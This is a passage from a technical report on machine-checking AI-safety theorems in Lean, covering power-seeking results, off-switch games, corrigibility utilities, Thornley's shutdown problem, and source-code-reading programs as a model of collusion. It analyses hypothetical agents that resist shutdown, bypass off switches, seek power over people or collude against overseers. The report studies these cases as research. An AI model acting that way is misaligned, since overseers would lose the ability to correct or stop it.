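Requiring the set to contain every permutation of its members fixes the lemma. Turner and colleagues state this condition in a later lemma, and the sets in their main theorems satisfy it, so the error does not affect those theorems. A prover working from the printed lemma would fail to prove it, but the counterexample is small enough that the prover would probably find it.

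Thorstad's restatement contains a similar slip. It defines "most" with a strict inequality between the two counts, where Turner and colleagues allow equality. If all states have the same reward, both counts are 0, so the strict version of the theorem is false. Thorstad also describes "most" as a claim about involutions, but the orbit uses all permutations. Only four of the six permutations of three states are involutions. If A, B and C start with rewards of 3, 2 and 1, two of those four put the highest reward at A and two put it at B or C.

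### Retargetable decision-makers

Real AI systems rarely act optimally, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) replaces the reward function with any parameter θ that influences a decision. A decision rule is retargetable from A to B if permuting the parameter can turn a preference for A into a preference for B.

For example, let θ be a whole number from 1 to 6, and let the rule choose A if θ = 1 and B otherwise. Swapping 1 with any other number changes the choice from A to B, so the rule is retargetable, and it chooses B for five of the six values. A rule that always chooses A is not retargetable.

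This extension should take a formalizer little extra work. The counting argument works for any finite group acting on any set of parameters, so a formalizer could sensibly prove it as a general lemma first and then derive the POWER theorem from it. The group should be finite because `Set.ncard`, Mathlib's usual way of counting a set as a natural number, returns 0 for infinite sets, which could make a comparison of counts trivially true.

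Showing that an actual training process is retargetable is harder. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies the idea to policies learned in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. It suggests that highly retargetable training procedures may eventually produce agents that seek power over people. A formal version would have to define the training procedure, its parameters and the behavior it produces. None of the libraries above lists such a definition for modern AI systems.

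Randomness also limits the theorems. If one route fails 1% of the time and another 2%, there may be no permutation that matches their visit distributions exactly. Turner and colleagues leave "almost similar" sets of outcomes to future work, so that case needs a new theorem before anyone can formalize it.

### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad argues that these theorems don't support the claim on which the argument for existential risk depends. He separates three claims:

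- Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- Many such agents would pursue power.
- They would pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

The risk argument depends on the third claim, which is much stronger than the first. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too.

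Thorstad's first complaint is that the theorems don't show that agents will have goals that threaten humanity. Avoiding shutdown matters if an agent already has such goals, but an agent could also seek POWER to help people. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents will accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

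A second objection is that the count is easy to change. Suppose we replace A with a "Dreamland" of five harmless states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. The best of the seven long-run rewards is then in Dreamland for five out of every seven permutations, so most reward functions favor going left. If real agents would behave this way, we could contain them by offering a Dreamland. If they would instead treat its five states as equivalent, we can learn little from counting states about whether they would avoid shutdown.

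The second possibility seems more plausible, and it shows how much the theorem depends on how the environment is described. The set of reward functions that treat all Dreamland states alike is not closed under permutation, so the counting argument doesn't cover it.

Thorstad's most important objection is that permutations of an agent's values may give no information about the values it is likely to have. It is not just luck that someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, rather than the reverse. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options increases the number of permutations that favor a crime, but hardly increases the chance that this person commits one. Thorstad expects a superintelligent system to learn human values at least well enough to avoid such reversals.

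### Replies, and what a proof could settle

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations are more likely than others, that designers try to specify good rewards, and that their theorems don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. They answer that it may still be hard to find rewards that avoid harmful power-seeking. The work on retargetability extends the argument from rewards to other influences on behavior, but it also counts parameter settings without showing which ones developers are likely to use.

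*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) replaces MDPs with finite decision trees and allows any utility function over final outcomes. Finite trees would be easier to formalize than MDPs because they need no discounting or limits. The paper defines three strengths of instrumental convergence and argues that convergence results are more likely to predict an agent's behavior if the agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. That argument is relevant to Thorstad's third claim, which concerns power on that scale.

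We can state the central disagreement as a formula. Suppose going right leads to n possible final states and going left leads to one, and that training is k times as likely to produce any given reward function that favors left as any given one that favors right. If all rewards differ, a patient agent goes right with probability n/(n + k). For n = 2 and k = 1 this is ⅔, as in the example. For k = 100 it is about 2% when n = 2, but 99% when n = 10,000. Thorstad's example of the old lady amounts to the claim that k grows along with n, so that adding bad options doesn't make a bad choice much more likely.

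Lean could check this formula, the Dreamland count and the exact conditions of every theorem above. It could also have caught the mistaken claim about discounting. But the proof would be valid for any k, so the actual value of k is an empirical question about training.

A proof also can't show that POWER is the right concept. The Alignment Forum post *categorical measure theoretic approach to optimal policies* objects that parts of the formalization don't match the intuitive ideas, and proposes an alternative formalization that is harder to work with. The MDP contains only one decision-maker, and Turner and colleagues say they don't yet understand formally when seeking POWER disempowers others. A theorem about that would need a model in which people also make choices, and a measure of how much the agent's actions reduce what those people can achieve.

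## What would machine-checking corrigibility theorems need?

Corrigibility theorems add a person who can switch the agent off, whereas the power-seeking theorems have one decision-maker. The simplest corrigibility theorem needs a few lines of Lean, but some of the most ambitious need repairs before anyone can formalize them. Web searches in December 2026 found no Lean proof of any theorem in this section, but they did not cover other proof assistants.

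### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot considering an action worth U to a human. The robot can act at once and bypass the off switch, shut itself down (worth 0), or wait for the human to allow the action or switch it off. The robot wants what is best for the human but is uncertain about U. The human knows U and allows the action exactly when U ≥ 0, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)].

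Suppose U is 10 or −20 with equal chance. Acting is worth −5, shutting down is worth 0, and waiting is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.

The theorem is that waiting is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better if U has some chance of being positive and some chance of being negative. The first part holds because max(U, 0) is at least both U and 0, so its expectation is at least both E[U] and 0. In Lean this takes two uses of the fact that integrals preserve inequalities.

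The strict part needs the hypothesis that U is integrable. If the expected gain is infinite and a loss is possible, Mathlib assigns 0 to both E[U] and E[max(U, 0)], so waiting appears to have no advantage.

In a corollary about a robot that knows U, the printed formula has two cases swapped. If U = 10 and the human wrongly switches the robot off 20% of the time, waiting is worth 8 and acting is worth 10, so the advantage of waiting is −2, but the printed formula gives +8. A prover that copied this formula would derive that waiting is always optimal, which contradicts the corollary.

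The modelling assumptions do most of the work:

- The human's choice must depend on U. If the human presses the switch at random, waiting is worth some fraction of E[U], which never beats the better of acting and shutting down.
- The human must be fairly reliable. If they choose wrongly with probability e, waiting in the example is worth 5 − 15e, so the robot prefers to shut itself down once e exceeds ⅓. If U is 20 or −10 instead, the robot bypasses the switch once e exceeds ⅓.
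- The robot's beliefs must be roughly right. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives scenarios in which a programmer's error in the reward model removes the incentive to obey. For instance, a robot that is wrongly certain that U = 10 gains nothing by waiting.

Carey would prefer guarantees that depend only on one small verified module rather than on the robot's whole prior and reward model. Verifying such a module would be a good use of a proof assistant.

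### When the human knows less than the AI

In Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. Suppose an AI has code for deleting files. Only the AI can see whether the code is legacy or modern, and only the human knows which version of the operating system is running. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code gives both players these payoffs:

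| System | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the human should allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. If the AI instead runs legacy code immediately and waits only with modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the highest possible. So under the best joint policy, the AI sometimes acts without consulting the human, even though the human is perfectly rational. Lean could confirm this by checking all 36 pairs of deterministic policies.

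The main positive result is that the AI can always wait without loss if its observation is independent of the state given the human's observation. The human could then simulate the AI's observation and decide just as well without it. The result should be easy to formalize for finite games.

*Game Theory in Lean4* has Bayesian games, in which players have private information, and tools for information design. A formalizer shouldn't replace "best joint policy" with the library's Nash equilibrium, because an equilibrium can have a lower payoff than the best joint policy. Suppose the AI runs the code if it is legacy and shuts down if it is modern, and the human would always refuse if asked. Neither player can gain by changing policy alone, so this is an equilibrium, but its payoff is only ½.

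Garber and colleagues also show that adding noise to the players' observations, independently or with shared randomness, can't raise the best joint payoff. More information can still make the AI wait less. In a variant with three system versions, the AI always waits when the human sees only the first digit of the version number, and the payoff is 1. When the human sees the whole number, the payoff rises to 4/3, but the AI runs one type of code without asking.

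The paper also states a converse: if one information structure does at least as well as another in every off-switch game, the second is a noisier version of the first. It takes this from a theorem of Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya on games with common payoffs. This converse is false for off-switch games, where the action either happens or doesn't.

For a counterexample, suppose there are three states and the AI sees nothing. Under structure 1, the human learns the state with probability ½ and otherwise learns nothing. Under structure 2, the human always learns one of the two false states, chosen by a fair coin. For each state, multiply its probability by the gain from acting instead of shutting down, and call the results x, y and z. Structure 1 is then at least as good in every game because

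|x| + |y| + |z| + |x + y + z| ≥ |x + y| + |y + z| + |z + x|,

which is Hlawka's inequality. But structure 2 is not a noisier version of structure 1, because someone who has learned nothing can't reliably name a false state. A formalizer should prove only the true direction, or allow games with more actions.

### Several agents

In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) consider a defender facing an adversary, as in network security. The defender can choose action α or β itself, or ask a human who sees the adversary's move and picks the better reply with probability p. Their theorem gives two inequalities under which asking the human is best.

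The inequalities multiply the defender's expected payoffs by the average probability of each adversary move. This is valid only if the payoffs and the moves are independent, but the adversary knows which game they are playing. Suppose two games are equally likely:

- In game 1, both players earn 1 if their actions match, and the adversary plays α.
- In game 2, both earn 1 if their actions differ, and the adversary plays β.

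Playing α earns the defender 1 for certain, while asking a human with p = 0.9 earns only 0.9. The theorem still implies that the defender should ask, because it requires only that the left sides of both inequalities be positive, and both equal 0.4. A formal proof would need to assume independence or keep each product inside the expectation.

The defender gains from asking a perfectly rational human only if it is uncertain which action is better. A corollary states that any uncertainty about the relevant payoffs makes the defender ask, but if α's payoff is 1 or 2 and β's is always 0, the defender gains nothing by asking.

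The results for two robots that both ought to ask are numerical, so there is no theorem to formalize yet. In some of the computed games, a robot becomes more willing to ask as the human becomes less rational. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, addresses whether corrigibility composes across several agents.

### Rewarding deference directly

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, doesn't rely on uncertainty to make an assistant defer. The assistant maximizes a weighted sum of five utilities:

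1. Deference: 1 for waiting, −1 for acting or shutting down without asking.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing whether the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: 1 if every message is true, otherwise −1.
4. Low impact: a penalty of up to 1 for affecting a list of auxiliary goals.
5. The task itself, worth between −B and B.

If B = 1 and the impact penalty is always 0 or 1, the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. Waiting then scores at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, and any other move scores at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2, so the assistant always waits. Lean could check this with basic arithmetic. The combination is an ordinary weighted sum and needs no special utility theory, although Nayebi calls it lexicographic.

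Nayebi's definition of switch access is an example of a fidelity problem. It counts a switch as working if waiting and then receiving an "off" command leads to an off state, but it also defines the off states to include every state reached that way. Every switch, even a broken one, therefore counts as working, and the penalty is always 0. Lean would accept a proof that the assistant preserves its switch, but the same proof would work for an assistant that destroys it. Specifying the off states separately would fix this.

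The low-impact claim is false without a further assumption. Suppose the task is to delete a file, keeping the file is an auxiliary goal, and the human approves whatever the assistant writes. Then no message can avoid the impact, but the proof assumes that some message can.

The benefit to the human is easier to prove. If the assistant always waits, and the human switches it off whenever shutdown has the higher expected value given what they know, the result is at least as good on average as immediate shutdown. Nayebi derives this from *Human Control* (2023), which uses causal models, but it also follows from applying the off-switch inequality to each possible state of the human's knowledge. To formalize the causal models, one could start from the influence diagrams in *Game Theory in Lean4*.

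### Many steps, and verification

Nayebi's theorem for repeated interaction bounds the probability of a violation when the assistant has learned its utilities imperfectly. Several parts need work:

- The abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem assumes a bound on the worst error over all histories. A small average error doesn't guarantee this.
- One step bounds the effect of a correction on later rewards by a constant ε₀, then continues as if the bound were Pε₀, where P is the probability that a correction is necessary. The smaller bound is right, because later rewards change only when there is something to correct, but it needs its own proof.
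- The conditions on the weights require a discount rate below 1/9, so a reward two steps away counts for less than 1/81 of a present one. The paper gives a limit of up to ⅓ and suggests clipping rewards above that.
- The guarantee of net benefit requires every safe step to be worth at least B on average. Since no step is worth more than B, this means exactly B, and the permitted learning error is then zero.
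- A "control meter" measures the human's loss of control. It starts at 0, is meant to stay between 0 and 1, and never rises on average under a corrigible policy. These conditions together force it to stay at 0 forever, while the formula for updating it allows negative values.

These definitions and proofs are from the July 2025 version, and Nayebi revised the paper that November.

Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave. Given any program, we can build an agent that runs it and misbehaves if and only if the program halts, so such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. Mathlib already has a proof that the halting problem is undecidable, so a formalizer mainly has to encode agents as programs. Nayebi's result doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular agent is safe.

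Two related claims are wrong as printed. One extends the result to verifiers with more computing power and classifies the set of misbehaving agents by the logical form of its definition, but its proof instead classifies the set of agents that never misbehave. The difference is easy to see for ordinary programs, where we can confirm misbehavior by running the agent until it happens, but no similar procedure confirms that it never will.

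The other claim is that safety up to a time limit is efficiently testable. Nayebi defines "safe" as having zero probability of misbehaving, but the proposed test accepts any agent whose estimated probability is below ¼. An agent that misbehaves 10% of the time would usually pass. An efficient test for probability zero is unlikely to exist, because it would give an efficient randomized algorithm for every problem in NP. We could build an agent that guesses a solution to a logical puzzle at random and misbehaves if the guess is correct, and the test would then show whether the puzzle has a solution.

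### Thornley's shutdown theorems

Elliott Thornley's version of the shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) restates Thornley's first theorem, in which the agent can leave the button alone or make a press more or less likely. The agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one to what it expects after one, and will try to cause the press if it has the opposite preference.

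The theorem has six assumptions:

- The agent's preferences are transitive.
- They don't depend on which other options are available.
- A higher chance of a better lottery is better.
- Moving probability between equally good lotteries makes no difference.
- The agent plans by backward induction.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button.

The agent uses backward induction to work out which lottery follows each outcome. The other assumptions reduce its choice to mixtures of one "pressed" and one "unpressed" lottery, and it picks the mixture that gives the most weight to the lottery it prefers. A formalizer should make the third assumption strict, since otherwise the agent could be indifferent between all the mixtures. None of the libraries above lists this combination of lotteries and planning, but the definitions would be short.

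Completeness is not among the assumptions, but it matters for the next step. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) summarizes that step as the claim that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have such preferences. Suppose an agent has no preference between shutting down after making 5 paperclips and continuing until it has made 10. If its preferences are complete, it is indifferent. It must then prefer continuing to 11 over shutting down at 5, so it will resist shutdown in that case. Lean could check this argument, but "useful" and "often" need definitions before it can check the general claim.

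### Incomplete preferences as a design

An agent with incomplete preferences can lack a preference in both paperclip cases. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where shutdown happens at the same time. In Lean, this preference relation is a simple preorder.

The agent also needs a rule for lotteries. Thornley's rule excludes an option if another does at least as well for every possible shutdown time, and better for some. Suppose that preventing shutdown costs one paperclip:

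| Option | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Paperclips if late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 50% | 3 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Prevent a press | 10% | 2 | 7 | 6.5 |

An agent that maximizes its average payoff prevents the button press. An agent following Thornley's rule leaves the button alone, because 3 > 2 and 8 > 7. But if preventing the press loses the agent nothing, the rule permits both options, so the design needs something more to rule out tampering in that case.

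The formal definition also has to cover shutdown times with probability zero. If prevention makes early shutdown impossible, the expected utility given early shutdown is undefined, but a formula that divides by the probability of early shutdown returns 0 in Lean. An agent whose outcomes under early shutdown all have negative utility would then treat prevention as an improvement.

The theory of choice without completeness has three parts. The first is a choice function, which specifies the options an agent may choose from each menu, usually those that no other option beats. The second is a rule for picking among them, perhaps at random. The third covers sequences of choices, where incomplete preferences can lead to the avoidable losses described earlier. Mathlib has preorders and maximal elements, but a formalizer would have to add the rules for lotteries and sequences. Villalobos's *Discrete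 Game Theory* includes a Lean library with partial preferences between sets of actions, but the library omits probabilities by design.

Thorstad objects that this literature neglects conditional preferences. A dog may want to eat something and still drop it when its owner asks. An AI system could prefer to shut down once someone asks it to. That would explain why it obeys a request, but it might still try to prevent the request unless it also objects to tampering. Thorstad notes that some responses reject Thornley's assumption of indifference to tampering.

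Thorstad also argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" on performance. For example, if a breakdown counts as a shutdown, an agent that follows Thornley's rule won't spend even one paperclip to avoid breaking down.

Benavoli and colleagues propose an agent that gives the shutdown instruction absolute priority and uses the task only to break ties. They show that a simpler agent, whose utility is the sum of a task value and a fixed value for being on or off, will sometimes disobey because it prefers the same state whatever the instruction is.

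Mathlib has lexicographic orders of this kind, but their extension to lotteries violates the continuity axiom, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't apply. An agent that compares probabilities of obedience first would give up any amount of task value to reduce the probability of disobedience by one in a trillion.

### Which results are ready

| Result | What it needs | Status |
|---|---|---|
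| Off-switch theorem | Integrals | Ready now |
| Deferring to a better-informed human | Finite Bayesian games, best joint policies | Ready now |
| Noise can't raise the best joint payoff | Information structures with shared randomness | New definitions |
| When a defender should ask | An independence assumption | Not yet precise |
| Nayebi's assistant always waits | Finite sums | Ready now |
| It preserves the switch and has no impact | Corrected definitions and assumptions | Not yet precise |
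| Nayebi's multi-step guarantees | Multi-step policies, repaired bounds | Not yet precise |
| Undecidability of misbehavior | Agents encoded as programs | New definitions |
| Thornley's first theorem | Lotteries, backward induction | New definitions |
| Useful agents often care about the button | Definitions of "useful" and "often" | Not yet precise |
| Thornley's rule for incomplete preferences | Choice functions, conditional expectations | New definitions |
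| Absolute priority for shutdown | Lexicographic preferences over lotteries | New definitions |

Some related work already has formal proofs. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* proves in Lean that a protocol for AI safety debates is correct. In these debates, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge with less computing power. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* formalizes games between programs that can read each other's source code and proves theorems about how nine such programs play against each other.

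*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), which models human oversight of AI, is the closest work to corrigibility. Its Lean file proves 17 theorems about increasing maps on ordered sets without using any axioms. These theorems support the paper's argument about irreversibility, but the file doesn't use Mathlib, so the inequalities that require real analysis remain unformalized.

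## Do missing foundations stop current AI provers?

The gaps in these libraries would matter less if AI provers could fill them as they worked. The strongest provers of late 2026 can usually prove the lemmas they need, although the work may be long and expensive. The evidence on missing definitions is more mixed, because people chose the definitions in most of the successes.

### Nash's theorem as a test case

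Nash's theorem is a useful test because Mathlib had no game theory when Morrison set the theorem as a LeanEval problem. The problem file supplied the definitions and the statement, and the notes sketched Nash's proof, but the provers had to build everything else.

The sketch uses a map that shifts each player toward better actions. Suppose a player takes action s with probability σ(s). Let g(s) be the player's average gain from always taking s instead, or 0 if there is no gain, and let G be the sum of g(s) over all the player's actions. The map changes σ(s) to

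(σ(s) + g(s))/(1 + G).

In matching pennies, for example, two players each show a coin, and the first wins £1 if the coins match and loses £1 if they don't. Suppose the first player shows heads half the time and the second shows heads three quarters of the time. The first player breaks even on average, but always showing heads would earn an average of ¾ − ¼ = £0.50 per round. The map therefore raises the first player's probability of heads from ½ to (½ + ½)/(1 + ½) = ⅔.

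The map is continuous, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves some combination of strategies unchanged. For that combination, g(s) = σ(s)G for each player and every action s. Each player uses at least one action that does no better than that player's average. For that action, g(s) = 0 and σ(s) > 0, so G = 0. No player can then gain by switching, so the combination is an equilibrium.

Mathlib lacked Brouwer's theorem, so a prover that followed this sketch had to prove it first and then extend it to combinations of several players' strategies. Most of the work comes before the final step to Nash's theorem, which takes up only about an eighth of the code in *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean*.

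The first of the four solutions came from ByteDance's Seed Prover on May 25, 2026. The others came from Logical Intelligence's Aleph Prover, Harmonic's Aristotle and an unnamed "stealth model".

These systems may have had earlier proofs to draw on, though. Morrison searched for earlier formal proofs but missed one in Lean that had been public since September 2025, despite having taken part in the discussion of its announcement (Morrison, 2025, *Nash equilibrium in finite games (Using Brouwer fixed point)*). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also published an Isabelle proof on May 7, 2026, in *Nash Equilibria for Finite Games in Isabelle/HOL*, with help from GPT-5.5. Their task was easier because Isabelle already had Brouwer's theorem.

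LeanEval checks whether a proof is valid but not where it came from, so a prover could have learned from the earlier Lean proof or copied parts of it. The four solutions therefore show that the gap in Mathlib did not stop the provers, but not that they could have succeeded without an existing proof.

The rest of the leaderboard is stronger evidence. Around the start of June, Seed Prover led Lean's rankings with 45 solved problems. By late November, Axiom Math's prover had solved 264. The two totals aren't directly comparable because the maintainers add problems over time. But the later list on Lean's site includes very hard theorems, such as Wang and Zahl's proof of the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture. Provers that can do this should be able to prove most of the lemmas missing from decision theory.

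The leaderboard provides less evidence about missing definitions, because Lean selects problems that people can state mostly with Mathlib's existing definitions. A solved problem also doesn't necessarily help the next prover, because the benchmark gives no credit for reusable code and Lean's submission rules let solvers keep their source private.

### The papers Garg left unfinished

Garg's project has the clearest record of gaps that did hold up work. The table shows what its four partly formalized papers were missing on July 2, 2026.

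| Subject of the paper | What was missing |
|---|---|
| Auctions for bundles of goods | Results from computational complexity theory |
| Approximately fair division | Running times for integer programming with a fixed number of variables |
| Voting over a continuous range of options | Convergence of a stochastic subgradient method, which moves downhill using noisy estimates of the slope |
| Under-reporting of local problems by residents | A derivation with Poisson processes (events at random times with a constant average rate) and stopping times (random times that one can recognize without knowing the future) |

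A search in December 2026 found no later report on these four papers, so they may still be incomplete. Parts of the missing theory do exist:

- Zhang's convergence theorem covers stochastic subgradient methods for strongly convex functions, whose curvature pulls the estimate toward the minimum at every step. Functions that are merely convex need a more general theorem.
- Axiom Math's prover has proved in Lean that a Turing machine can multiply n-digit numbers in time proportional to n log n. This is a theorem about running time, like the one missing for fair division.
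- Ilin's archive has a 135,818-line project on the hardness of a problem about lattices. It shows that hardness proofs are feasible in Lean, though the auction paper needs a different one.
- Garg's own shared library already has some material on Poisson processes.

Garg describes these foundations as beyond the project's current scope and is waiting for CSLib to supply the complexity theory, so their absence doesn't show that the agent tried to build them and failed. The four papers are better evidence of what one researcher considered worth building than of what a prover can do.

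The completed papers show how much code missing foundations can add. Formalizing a paper on surge pricing took 142,948 lines of Lean, and one on test-optional college admissions took 125,744. Much of this code defines and proves facts about equilibria in which a strategy is optimal except on a set of probability zero. Gale and Shapley's paper on stable matching took only 388 lines of its own, because the agent had moved most of the theory into a shared library.

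One paper uses about a week's quota of a $200-a-month plan, or roughly $50. By June 5, 13 papers were complete and about five more were in progress. At OpenAI's pay-per-token rates, that work would have cost about $16,400, or around $900 to $1,300 per paper. About 97% of the tokens were cached input, text the model had already processed and was reading again. Garg hopes a fuller shared library will reduce the cost, especially for continuous probability.

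Garg counts 20 papers as complete, meaning that Lean accepts the proofs and a language model approves the translations. But people had begun to check the translated statements of only one of the 24 papers, and had reviewed 10 of its 27 statements.

### Programs that read each other's source code

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalizes games between programs that can read each other's source code, a subject that needs much more new theory than Nash's theorem. It studies these games partly as a model of AI agents that might collude against the people overseeing them.

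The programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program called DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") searches all proofs of at most k symbols for one showing that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise. CupodBot is the same program with the two actions swapped, so it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.

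Two copies of DupocBot cooperate when k is large enough, even though each waits for a proof about the other. If a short enough proof of their cooperation exists, both copies will find it and cooperate, which makes the proved statement true. By Löb's theorem, a proof system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length shows that the proof the two copies are looking for exists.

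Duclaux and colleagues also solved the open problem of what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Their proof system treats the two actions symmetrically, so swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length.

1. Suppose DupocBot finds a proof that CupodBot will cooperate. Swapping the actions gives an equally long proof that DupocBot will defect.
2. CupodBot finds that second proof and defects. But the system proves only true statements, so the first proof can't exist.
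3. DupocBot therefore finds no proof and defects.
4. If CupodBot found a proof that DupocBot will defect, swapping the actions would give the proof that step 2 rules out. So CupodBot finds nothing either, and cooperates.

To state this in Lean, Duclaux and colleagues needed a small programming language for the players, rules for running two programs against each other, and a formal proof system that measures the length of each proof. The proof system is ordinary arithmetic with two extra constants, one for each action. They built it on Foundation, a Lean library for mathematical logic, and added ten definitions that a reader has to trust.

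The development has about 159,000 lines and took about two months. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models wrote most of the code, but people designed the definitions, statements and overall structure. The proofs contain no `sorry` and use only Lean's standard axioms.

Foundation probably saved a lot of work. For comparison, Ilin's archive includes a 55,430-line human-written development of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which also need formal arithmetic and a theory of provability.

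The main analysis uses eight programs, which form 36 pairs, including each program against itself. Lean proofs establish the outcome for 34 of these pairs when k is large. The other two outcomes depend on an unsolved problem in mathematics, so no library could currently supply them.

One of these pairs is DupocBot and DBot, a program that defects only against opponents that would cooperate with an unconditional defector. DupocBot would not cooperate with such a defector, because its search for a proof would fail. DBot therefore cooperates with DupocBot. But to establish this, DupocBot needs a proof of at most k symbols that its own search against the defector, through proofs of that length, would fail. No one knows whether such a short proof exists. Duclaux and colleagues show that if it does, the proof system has a proof of about n symbols that it contains no contradiction of length n, and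 whether it has one is also an open question.

This project is good evidence that agents can build a large theory around unfamiliar concepts. People made the main design choices, so it is much weaker evidence about whether an agent could have found suitable definitions alone.

### Tests that vary the library

None of these projects has a control group. *TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the same exercises with and without Mathlib's definitions. It takes 150 exercises from Terence Tao's Lean companion to an analysis textbook. The companion builds many concepts from scratch, and *TaoBench* translates each exercise into an equivalent statement in Mathlib's terms. The table shows the share of exercises each model solved, for some of the models tested.

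| Model | Attempts per exercise | Mathlib's definitions | Tao's definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 128 | 72.7% | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 128 | 69.3% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 8 | 64.7% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 60.7% | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 70.0% | 47.3% |

The specialized provers, which include the first two models in the table, lost about 26 percentage points on average. The loss depended heavily on the number of new definitions. On exercises with none, these provers solved 68.1% of the Mathlib versions and 67.1% of Tao's. On exercises with ten or more, they solved 53.4% and 6.4%.

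Taylor and colleagues attribute the gap to the provers' difficulty with unfamiliar definitions, but missing lemmas could also explain much of it. The prompts contained what was needed to state each exercise, which was often not enough to prove it. One exercise is to prove that if a property holds for n, and holds for m whenever it holds for m + 1, then it holds for every number up to n (backward induction). Goedel-Prover-V2-32B succeeded in 64 of 128 attempts with Mathlib's natural numbers and in none with Tao's. Mathlib has many lemmas about the order of the natural numbers, whereas with Tao's definitions the prover had to reprove the ones it needed.

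When Taylor and colleagues removed new definitions from the prompt, all the specialized provers did worse, and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B fell from 49.3% to 30.0%. These results don't support their suggestion that including the definitions can be harmful.

The models date from 2025, and the specialized provers had at most 8,192 tokens of reasoning per attempt, while Garg's agent can work on one paper overnight. A current agent could prove the facts about Tao's natural numbers once and reuse them, so the 6.4% is a poor guide to what provers can do now. But the basic problem remains, because any new definition starts without lemmas.

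The benchmark *CAM-Bench* (2026) covers optimization, numerical linear algebra and numerical analysis. Agents did better than models that made 32 separate attempts, but still left many problems unsolved in May 2026. One persistent difficulty was connecting the problems to the right parts of Mathlib. Another benchmark, *TheoremBench* (2026), poses each theorem both on its own and with relevant earlier results as explicit assumptions. This is closer to a test of missing lemmas, but the second format also changes the task by breaking the theorem into smaller ones.

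*AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (November 2026) compares kinds of help more directly, using agents that formalized problems from scientific software. Feedback from Lean mainly helped the agents correct syntax errors and find theorems, while access to relevant libraries helped them finish individual proofs. Overall correctness improved most when experts fixed the definitions, the assumptions and the relations between different levels of the problem. Without this, agents sometimes weakened a theorem or added an unsound assumption. The study concerns numerical software, but decision theory poses the same risk, since an agent formalizing it also has to choose how to represent beliefs, actions and payoffs.

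According to Ilin, an audit of LeanEval found that provers' solutions reused his archive more than any other outside repository. This shows that reuse is convenient, but not that the provers would have failed without the archive.

Lean now lets solutions import the archive and two other libraries, on finite simple groups and algebraic geometry. In autumn 2026, the last two were still unusable in the benchmark because they relied on different versions of Lean or Mathlib. A prover may therefore be unable to use a theorem that is already in a public library.

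### Do provers need shared definitions?

One view is that strong provers build the theory they lack, so a library mainly saves time and money. Nash's theorem, the rest of the leaderboard and the game theory of programs that read each other's source code all support this. Some benchmark designers now assume it. *AutoformBench* (2026) instructs agents to build missing theory as part of the task. An agent that gives up before using a tenth of its budget gets a further prompt saying that missing lemmas are no reason to stop. Some apparent failures may therefore come from agents that stop too early.

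The opposing view is that the lack of shared definitions is still the constraint. Ilin argues that Mathlib lacks the definitions and theorems needed for much of current research, and that strict human review keeps its growth linear. Agents can write code much faster than people can review it. If each project invents its own definitions, someone has to check all of them, and a lemma about one project's definition may not apply to another's. In the study of scientific software, expert choices helped more than library access did, which supports this view.

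The first view seems right about lemmas. Measurable selection theorems, for example, have textbook proofs, and a formalizer can state them with concepts Mathlib already has. Their absence is therefore unlikely to stop a current prover, though proving them would take extra work. The same is true of most of the missing steps in the complete-class theorem.

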